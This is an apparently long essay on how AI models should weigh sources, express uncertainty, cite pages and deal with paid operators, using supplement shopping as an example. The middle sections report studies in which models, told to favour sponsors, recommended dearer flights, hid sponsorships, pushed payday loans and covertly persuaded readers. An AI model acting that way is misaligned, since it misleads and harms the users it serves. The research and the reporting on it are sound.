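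In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had a median of 9, which gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Readers trusted the long explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers. Opening with "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

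Hedges therefore help if they appear only where the assistant is less certain. The over-cautious collagen answer hedges everything, so its hedges can't help the reader distinguish the claim about hydration from the claim about wrinkles. This evidence comes from old models answering exam questions, however, and even the matched wording didn't improve the readers' own choices on the multiple-choice questions.

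Warren and colleagues found weaker effects. Participants rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the labels, which the researchers had assigned regardless of correctness, influenced readers about as much as correctness did. Four of the six researchers worked on the study at Meta, which has its own chatbot, but a finding that such labels have little effect hardly promotes that product.

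Readers can also interpret confidence percentages differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked. "Only two small trials have tested this" is harder to misread than "60% confident".

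More detail about uncertainty can also discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning. This group clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. Both groups answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Perhaps the diagram made people feel that the answer had already been checked.

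### Links that reassure people who don't open them

The 56% in that study is far above the 1% in Google's AI summaries, probably because the participants were being tested on hard questions with links and a search box in front of them. Other studies found rates closer to the low end. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had people ask ChatGPT their own questions. Those who received citations checked them for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine assistants. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, but the students were mostly very satisfied with the answers.

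People say they are more careful than this. In Warren and colleagues' survey, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, though only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

Links affect trust even when readers don't open them. Li and Aral found that people trusted AI answers more when they included reference links, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations came from somebody else's question, although relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, but *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites other research in which a larger number made answers seem more credible.

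Links can still help people judge answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. These results are compatible if links reassure people who don't open them and inform those who do.

An assistant could reduce the effort by quoting the sentence it relies on. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts for this reason. An explanation from the model seems to be a poor substitute. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how well full source texts, retrieved passages and model-written explanations helped people check data that an AI system had extracted. People worked quickly with the explanations but were less likely to notice errors.

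Naming an author may also distract readers from the argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers who saw no author labels were slightly less confident about comments that contained a fallacy (3.79) than about sound ones (3.90). When labels showed whether a human or an AI had written the comment, the drop was no longer significant. The difference between the two conditions wasn't significant either, so this evidence is only suggestive.

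### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

A reader who does open a link may find that the page doesn't support the claim. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). One included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was on none of the cited pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked Overviews for searches that were trending in March and April (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested how GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited biomedical papers.

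| Audit | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements about health | About 57% supported (plausible range 45% to 69%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims, mostly about sport and entertainment | 89% supported |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 37% supported the claim, 47% partly did, 16% were the wrong paper |

The two audits of Google produced different figures for several reasons. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions, and checked each statement against the pages attached to it. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited. Their sample also had only 74 Overviews about health and 5 about beauty and fashion, so the lower figure is the better guide for a question about supplements.

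Neither audit covers the sources this subject depends on most. Xu and colleagues excluded YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Reddit, and Agnoli and colleagues couldn't retrieve social media threads. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited videos. Some of the claims lacked support in the cited video, and the rate varied by subject and by how strictly the researchers judged support.

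Agnoli and colleagues counted 21% of all health statements as factual claims with no citation to check. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (18%) than for low-risk ones (6%).

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. They found no relationship between these scores and the share of supported statements, and Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation is that the model writes mainly from its training and finds matching pages afterwards. An assistant that works this way should at least compare each sentence with the page it will cite before attaching the link, and weaken the sentence if the page is more cautious.

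An answer can match its source exactly and still mislead. "Collagen firms the skin in eight weeks", linked to a sponsored review containing those words, would pass all three audits. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes also checking whether the answer preserves the source's material connection (here, the sponsorship) as well as its claim. The researchers have built software to record this but haven't yet measured how often answers omit the connection.

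### How much to write, and how hard to correct

Short answers leave out important content. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raise readers' confidence whether or not the answers are right. An assistant can handle both problems by cutting praise, background and general warnings before it cuts a condition that might apply to the user. The three collagen answers are almost the same length, but only one mentions the allergy.

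An assistant can put some detail behind a "more" button or leave it for a follow-up question. Most users will never see that detail, so the main answer has to include anything that could change their decision. For example, if sellers paid for most of the trials behind a claim, the main answer has to say so, but it can leave the names of the individual trials for later.

Checking also takes effort from the user. Kubsch points out that people who question everything an AI system tells them repeat the work it was supposed to save. Someone choosing a lip balm shouldn't have to read about its maker's research budget.

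An assistant should also consider how far to press its judgement on a user who wants something else. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Most also said they would trust a model less if it didn't. But users who want a model to weigh sources may not want a lecture, and a person can know that the evidence for collagen is weak and still enjoy taking it.

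The assistant should correct a factual belief that the decision depends on, normally only once, and leave the user's tastes and budget to her. If she replies that she knows about the trials and wants the powder that dissolves best in coffee, it should name that powder and not describe it as worse than it is to discourage her.

The assistant should be more insistent if a mistake could injure the user. Suppose she writes that a creator's collagen routine cleared up his eczema, so she is going to stop using her prescribed cream. The assistant should first advise her not to stop without talking to whoever prescribed it, even if she only asked where to buy the powder.

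## When the assistant's operator is paid

An assistant that judges every creator and brand fairly could still give slanted advice if its operator, the company that runs it, earns money from sellers. If a supplement brand pays the operator, the assistant's recommendation of that brand's collagen comes from a source with a material connection. Users can't see the instructions an operator gives its model, so this connection is harder to spot than a shop link on a creator's profile.

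### How operators earn money from shopping questions

| Arrangement | What the seller pays for | How it could distort advice on collagen |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad beside the answer | Space on the screen | Hardly at all, if the model that writes the answer knows nothing about the ad |
| Sponsored item inside the answer | A mention or a higher position | The assistant names the sponsor's powder first or praises it more |
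| Commission | Each sale made through the assistant | The assistant recommends some powder when none is worth buying |
| Retailer's own assistant | Often a place in the shop's listings | The assistant compares only what the shop stocks and favours what earns most |

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. By the end of August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries and earning $1 billion a year from them at its current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its target for 2030 is $100 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

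The ads appear below ChatGPT's answer with a label. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Someone who has just read ChatGPT's advice on collagen could then ask a brand's agent the same questions in the same way, so OpenAI needs to make it very obvious that they are now talking to a seller.

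Operators can also earn commissions. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products appeared. But whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout could affect its ranking among merchants selling the same product.

Other companies have made different choices:

- Google began putting labelled ads in AI Overviews in 2024. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.
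- Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant since December 2025 to choose ads for them on its other services, such as Instagram. A question about wrinkles could therefore lead to an ad for a serum days later.
- Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads, and that advertisers would neither influence its answers nor pay for product placements in them.
- Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has shown sponsored products in it.

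### What OpenAI's separation covers

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT has no access to them unless the user shares one. This is a stronger safeguard than telling a model to ignore its sponsors, because a model can't favour advertisers it can't identify.

Emma Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT from outside using 91 simulated accounts and found that it kept ads separate from its text, according to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). An outside audit can confirm where ads appear, but it can't establish whether commercial considerations affected the model's training.

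Separating ads from answers protects the answer, but advertisers' money can still affect which ad appears. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it would show the most relevant ad first. By October, its help page also listed advertisers' bids as a factor. A collagen ad under an answer about collagen may be there partly because the brand bid more than its rivals.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, though health companies that meet its conditions can advertise in other conversations. WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose both advertise in ChatGPT (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). A question about stopping an eczema cream is clearly about personal health, but "Which collagen powder dissolves best?" could count as health or shopping, and OpenAI's help page doesn't specify which. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from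 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the wider problem of how a model can recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

An operator could instead tell its model who the sponsors are. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models behave in this situation. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, suggested prioritising certain airlines but left the model free to put the customer first. Sponsored flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, and the researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that no airline's reputation would affect the average.

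The experiments covered seven ways a model could serve the company at the user's expense. It could recommend a more expensive product, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor, describe the sponsor too favourably, hide the sponsorship, or hide a drawback such as the price. It could also send the user to a sponsor for a task it could do itself, or promote something harmful.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight over half the time. The table shows averages for five of the newer models. In the last two columns, the user had asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor.

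| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsor anyway | Left out the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive flight least often but almost never mentioned the sponsorship, while Grok 4.1 Fast did nearly the reverse. Testing only one of these behaviours would therefore give a misleading ranking of the models. The paper's text gives lower interruption rates for Claude Opus 4.5 than the table used for these averages.

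The models misled users through emphasis and omission. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but in 96% of cases Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. Omitting the price was rarer, at 21% on average, and mostly occurred in weaker models.

Users who seemed well off received the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. To find out what else the models responded to, Wu and colleagues told them the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this formula:

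log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ*rc*₁

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model recommends the sponsor and the probability that it doesn't. The unsponsored flight costs *c*₀ and the sponsored one *c*₁, *w* is the user's wealth, and *r* is the commission rate, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much the extra cost to the user reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the company's commission increases it.

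Most models had a strong starting inclination and responded to the user's costs, but few responded consistently to the commission. They seem to have favoured the sponsor mainly to follow instructions in the prompt, not because of the commission. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that a bigger commission could hardly have made them do so more often.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably protect users. Many models recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

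In the most serious test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the loans at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time.

### How far these results apply to real assistants

The travel blog View from the Wing objected that the models were only following instructions (*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*). The blog is right that the study doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering anyone, because the researchers created the incentive themselves. But following instructions doesn't explain the loan results, because the prompt asked for a promotion only if it helped the user, and a payday loan rarely helps someone already struggling with debt.

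The blog also objected that the researchers treated the cheapest flight as the best one, when a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline. But the researchers assigned sponsors at random, so the more expensive airline was no more likely to be better. The objection would be stronger for skincare, where a more expensive product sometimes has a texture the user prefers.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with broadly similar results. It also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. Perhaps listing both prices side by side made the models less likely to recommend the more expensive flight.

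Someone choosing creatine could ask for a table comparing powders by price per gram, dose and lab test results before asking for a recommendation. This only helps people who know to ask, and only if the operator hasn't left cheaper powders out of the search.

### Shoppers and "Sponsored" labels

A slanted recommendation does less damage if users notice the slant and discount it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

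The last column shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
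| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Neutral placement in a chatbot had no significantly greater effect than placement in search. Persuasion by the chatbot caused the large increase, to nearly three times the rate in search.

The warning and labels together lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. But even a 12-point drop would have left most of the effect of persuasion in place. Many people in the labelled group still didn't report that the chatbot favoured certain books. Perhaps some saw the labels but didn't think of ordinary advertising as bias.

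The persuasion may not have harmed these readers much. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was only about 5 percentage points lower. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and a reader soon finds out whether she likes a novel. A supplement buyer has no such protection, because a brand may pay for promotion when its powder wouldn't sell on merit, and she may never find out whether it worked.

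None of the five groups saw anything like ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below the model's answer and aren't visible to the model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against telling the model to sell than against placing ads near its answers.

In an earlier experiment, *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that could work personalised product promotions into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the promotions and preferred replies with hidden ones. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, people often failed to recognise the ads even when the answer carried a disclosure.

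### When an agent does the buying

Some users let an agent choose and order the powder. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents avoided products tagged "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed. Some caution makes sense, but a tag doesn't make a powder worse. If honest labels reduce sales, sellers will also want to pay for unlabelled promotion instead, such as endorsements.

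According to Pouryousef and colleagues, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, September 2026) found that the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakened when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. The same model could therefore judge a sponsored collagen powder more leniently in a shop's app than in an assistant that works only for the buyer.

Ads can also reach an agent through outside tools, such as a price-comparison service, whose operators earn money from the ads. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues searched for such ads on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools. They found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and the agent's model could still drop that label when it wrote its answer. They propose attaching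 the sponsor's name and commercial relationship to each item as structured data, so the app can display them regardless of what the model writes.

### The arguments for and against advertising

OpenAI's main argument is that ads help pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users. Many of them couldn't afford a subscription. A labelled collagen ad under a sound answer distracts such a user only briefly, but without the assistant she might not get the answer.

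Critics can reply that this burden falls mostly on poorer people. Lurie's team found that accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. OpenAI partly meets the objection by letting free users turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

Advertising can also tell people about products they would want. A small firm with a cheap, laboratory-tested creatine may have no reviews, so an assistant would probably never mention it. An ad lets the firm reach buyers without paying influencers. However, the firm that can bid the most for an ad is often the one that profits most on each sale, and in supplements that may well be the firm selling a cheap ingredient at a high price.

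The most important disagreement is over whether ads will stay separate from answers. Defenders of the separation can point out that a labelled box is easy to inspect, and that a company caught selling its answers would lose its users' trust. Sceptics expect commercial pressure to end the separation. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* argues that the best kind of ad is one that nobody recognises as an ad, and predicts that OpenAI will move beyond labelled boxes. OpenAI says it will keep its principles, but it also plans to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways". Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with sponsored content once described chat advertising as a "last resort".

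If payment started to affect the answers, outsiders would struggle to prove it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that assistants often change their product picks when somebody repeats the same request, so one odd recommendation doesn't show that payment influenced it. Suppose payment raised the share of answers that recommend Brand A from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an auditor would need about 290 answers with the payment and 290 without it, and only the operator could supply the second set.

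On this evidence, it is acceptable for an operator to show ads beside the answer if the model can't see them, but not to take payment for what the answer recommends. Banning all ads would solve less of the problem than it seems to, because an operator without ads can still earn commissions.

### What a paid operator owes its users

The operator should withhold information about who pays, and how much, from the system that chooses and orders products, since a model that knows who the sponsors are may favour them even when told not to. If the operator earns commissions, equal rates would remove the financial reason to prefer one collagen powder over another. The operator would still earn money only when people buy, so it should also check how often the assistant advises them to buy nothing.

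If payment has affected which products appear, the assistant should say who paid, next to the product concerned. Suppose ten powders are equally likely to be the best, and an assistant recommends its sponsor's powder half the time regardless of merit and the best one otherwise. It then recommends the best powder 55% of the time. A user who knows which brand is the sponsor can tell that the sponsor's powder, when recommended, has only an 18% chance of being the best, while any other recommended powder is certain to be. A general notice that "we may earn money from some recommendations" doesn't let her tell these cases apart.

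Labels alone did little to stop people choosing sponsored books, so the assistant should also name the best unpaid alternative and give the difference that matters. For creatine, it could write:

> Brand D pays to appear in this app. Brand C doesn't, and it sells the same plain creatine monohydrate for about half the price per gram. I'd buy Brand C.

Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* frames the choice for policymakers more broadly: either agents should work for their users, or users should understand when an agent works for a company. A retailer's assistant can reasonably take the second course, since customers don't expect a shop to advertise its rivals. But the assistant should say that it compares only the shop's own stock, and it should still tell a customer who wants fewer wrinkles that collagen probably isn't worth buying.

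## Who holds the assistant to account for its judgements of credibility

An assistant can misjudge a source even when its operator takes no money from sellers. Suppose a pharmacist called Ana reviews supplements in videos and sells nothing. The assistant gives her almost no weight because it confuses her with another Ana, who hid her sponsorships. Users who ask about collagen then get someone else's advice. Nobody tells Ana, she can't see the reason, and she has nowhere to send a correction. Even the developer may struggle to find the cause, because there is usually no stored score to check. Training, search ranking and the operator's instructions combine to produce her low weight.

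People also misjudge credibility, but their mistakes are more spread out than a model's. If 1 in 20 shop assistants wrongly distrusts a small brand, the brand loses about 5% of their recommendations. If a model with hundreds of millions of users wrongly distrusts it, the brand could lose nearly all of that model's recommendations. Users who switch to a rival assistant may run into the same mistake, since Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources alike.

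Search engines have had similar power for more than twenty years. A brand can ask an assistant about itself, but the answers vary between users and between repeated requests, so the brand sees only a sample of them. It can see who was recommended, but it doesn't learn why.

### What a novice can check and what an assistant can

To hold an assistant to account, people need some idea of how to judge experts well. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge herself, and lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

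| Evidence | Why it is hard for a novice | What an assistant can check |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She can't assess the technical parts | Cited trials, doses and arithmetic |
| Agreement from other experts | They may be following each other | Shared sources, if it can trace them |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | She may not know what a credential is worth | Registers, specialties, who issued the credential |
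| Interests and biases | Some are secret, and some affect a whole field | Shops, discount codes and declared ties, but not secret deals |
| Track records | She needs past answers that she can judge | Old claims against later lab tests, recalls and trials |

A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are. An assistant can rely less on such impressions because it can read the trial the experts are arguing about.

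On agreement, Goldman shows exactly when a second expert adds something. Once expert X has endorsed a claim, agreement from expert Y multiplies the odds that it is true by:

*P*(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) / *P*(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)

If a dermatologist repeats 80% of a famous colleague's claims about collagen, whether they are true or false, her agreement adds no evidence. She is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same holds if she repeats only 40% of them. If she reads the trials first, and would agree 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right. Her agreement counts as evidence if she is more likely to agree when he is right, even if she isn't fully independent of him.

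Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing outside on the day can see whether the prediction was right. If Ana says in March that a creatine powder contains half the stated dose and a laboratory publishes its measurements in June, anyone can check her claim against them. An assistant could do this for every video she has made, which no viewer would. But it would have to store the results, so the developer would be keeping a file on a named person, and errors in that file could harm her.

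A track record should also count only for similar questions. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log from a fictional village, in which one person had forecast the river's level correctly 18 times and another 10 times. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely claims were to be true when each person endorsed them. GPT-5 rated a new river forecast 19 points higher when it came from the better forecaster, and rated natural explanations of village events, such as blaming a fever on the goat pens, 20 points higher when they came from him. DeepSeek-V3 also trusted him about as much on these events as on rivers, while Llama 3.3 hardly extended his record to them. A good forecaster may be a careful person in general, which justifies some extra trust, but skill at forecasting rivers is little evidence of knowledge about fevers. A model with this habit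 could trust a creator's claims about wrinkles because she has always been right about prices.

### The case for and against deferring to institutions

An assistant could avoid most of these judgements by following official bodies, such as medicines regulators and dermatology associations. These bodies have usually seen more evidence than any creator, many publish their methods, and a government agency answers to courts and legislators. A brand that disagrees with a regulator also knows whom to persuade. The open models that Schuster and colleagues tested already generally favoured government sources over individuals.

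Critics of deference point first to industry's influence on the evidence that institutions read. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports with company sponsors. Part of the gap may exist because companies test the drugs they expect to succeed. Goldman worries more about bias that affects a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again.

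A field can also miss evidence because it leaves people out. Dermatology textbooks, for example, have long included far fewer photographs of dark skin than of light skin. People with dark skin who share their experiences on a forum may therefore know things about irritation and dark marks that official advice omits.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If he is right, an assistant should be wary of one dermatologist's hunch about a new ingredient. His argument gives less reason to doubt an institution that bases its advice on controlled trials, which exist partly to correct for such biases.

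Institutions can also be slow, as people with eczema found. During the 2010s, patients in online groups described burning and spreading redness after they stopped long-term use of steroid creams, a standard eczema treatment. Many said their doctors had told them it was only the eczema coming back. Dermatologists had reported such reactions decades earlier, but official advice rarely mentioned them. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, warned doctors about severe withdrawal reactions in September 2021 and announced clearer labels on the creams in 2024.

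In 2018, an assistant that deferred entirely to official advice would have told these patients they were mistaken. Deferring to the groups instead might have caused more harm, because some members urged people to give up steroids altogether. The MHRA regards the severe reactions as rare and the creams as safe and effective when used correctly. Like other user reports, the patients' accounts were much better evidence of what they felt than of what caused it.

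The best answer in 2018 would have started from the official position and added that many patients described the same reaction, that medical journals had reported some similar cases, and that nobody should stop suddenly without talking to a doctor. An assistant can treat official advice as a strong default and still tell users when many first-hand reports conflict with it.

### An "epistemic constitution"

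Loi proposes that developers write rules like this one into an epistemic constitution, an explicit set of rules for how an AI system weighs evidence, judges sources and expresses uncertainty. Outsiders could then read and challenge those rules.

His evidence that models lack such rules comes partly from the audit of political arguments mentioned earlier. In 8 of its 26 conversations, the model gave every source the same rating. At the end of one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that an argument's strength depends on its reasoning and not on who makes it. At the end of a conversation where its ratings had varied by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, it wrote that considering the source was important. Either principle can be right in some circumstances, but the model never explained which. Two of Ana's viewers who asked why the assistant ignored her could get opposite explanations.

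Loi contrasts a "Platonic" constitution, which would fix the correct method in advance and normally ignore who is speaking, with a "Liberal" one, which sets procedures and lets the system reason about sources case by case. He prefers the Liberal one. Adapting a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he asks whether people who want a shared, self-correcting search for truth could reasonably reject a procedure. A small creator could reasonably reject "ignore anyone with fewer than 10,000 followers". A brand's chemist would find it harder to reject "give little weight to unpublished trials from the maker", because the rule also protects her from her rivals' claims.

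He suggests eight principles. A system should:

- make its reasons open to examination
- give credit to statements that cost the speaker something
- answer challenges with reasons
- change its approach for good reasons but not under social pressure
- express the right amount of confidence
- show whether a claim came from training, inference or retrieval
- represent disagreements fairly
- give the same judgement when someone rephrases the question.

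Four further "orientations" cover what the system should look into: what position a speaker would normally take, what she loses by departing from it, whether the system can check her claim directly, and what she is in a position to know.

Loi also guards against prejudice by requiring the system to base a speaker's expected position on her record and public commitments, not on assumptions about her group. He cites a study by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale in which a model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement had no source and at 0% when it came from "a person from China". The 0% score reflected an assumption that a Chinese person would share the government's view. An assistant could make a similar mistake by treating any herbalist as an opponent of medicine.

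One objection to the proposal, which Loi accepts, is that two systems could follow the same principles and reach different judgements. That may be healthy for debate, but it leaves Ana unable to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference of opinion. She would be better off with definite rules, but Loi doubts that anyone could write enough of them, since what people risk by speaking out varies endlessly between political groups. Skincare and supplements present fewer common situations, and the FTC has already written worked examples for many of them. A mostly rule-based constitution therefore looks more practical here than in politics.

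The principles are also untested. Loi leaves open how developers would implement them and whether current methods would work. He concedes that a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its rating, so a system could formally satisfy the first principle without revealing what caused the rating. A constitution for the model's reasoning also doesn't give Ana anyone to complain to.

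### How human raters answer for their judgements

Human judges need rules too. In *Label Over Logic?*, people who remembered the author label rated comments 3.90 overall on average when the label named a human and 3.14 when it named an AI. Google and the company NewsGuard each run a large rating scheme that shows what explicit rules for people can achieve.

Google uses more than 10,000 people around the world to rate search results, and publishes their instructions. *General Guidelines* (2025) has a special category for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could harm someone's health, finances or safety. Raters look for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. They value first-hand experience in product reviews but expect expertise behind medical advice. They also consider the reputation of the individual creator as well as the website, as Search Engine Land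 reported when Google introduced the change. The September 2025 version includes examples for rating AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

*An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains that Google uses these ratings to test proposed changes to its search system. The ratings don't directly change where a page appears, so the owner of a collagen site that falls from third place to thirtieth can read all 182 pages of the rater guidelines without learning why.

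NewsGuard rates news and information websites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points, gathering information responsibly 18, and labelling advertising 7.5. A "Nutrition Label" explains the result on each criterion with evidence, the publisher's comments and the site's rating history. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard contacts it before publishing the rating.

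Publishers can report errors or ask for a new review after changing their practices. Nearly a quarter of the sites NewsGuard has rated have changed something to raise their scores, according to its *Updates to Ratings*.

NewsGuard's weights would need changing for product advice. A review site that hid its affiliate commissions and its owner, but passed everything else, would score 85 and count as "generally credible". NewsGuard also doesn't score platforms that mainly host users' posts, so its website scores help little in choosing between two creators on the same platform.

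| | Google's ordinary rankings | NewsGuard | A typical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public guidelines for raters, but not the ranking formula | Public, with weights | General principles |
| Reasons for one judgement | None | Written, for each criterion | Only if a user asks, and possibly not the real ones |
| Notice to those it judges | None | Before publication, if a site may fail | None |
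| Correction | None for position alone, though sites can appeal penalties imposed by staff | Error reports and new reviews | General feedback |

### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard publishes its judgements but has still been attacked for them. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where to place ads, so a low score can cost a website money. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the FTC, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

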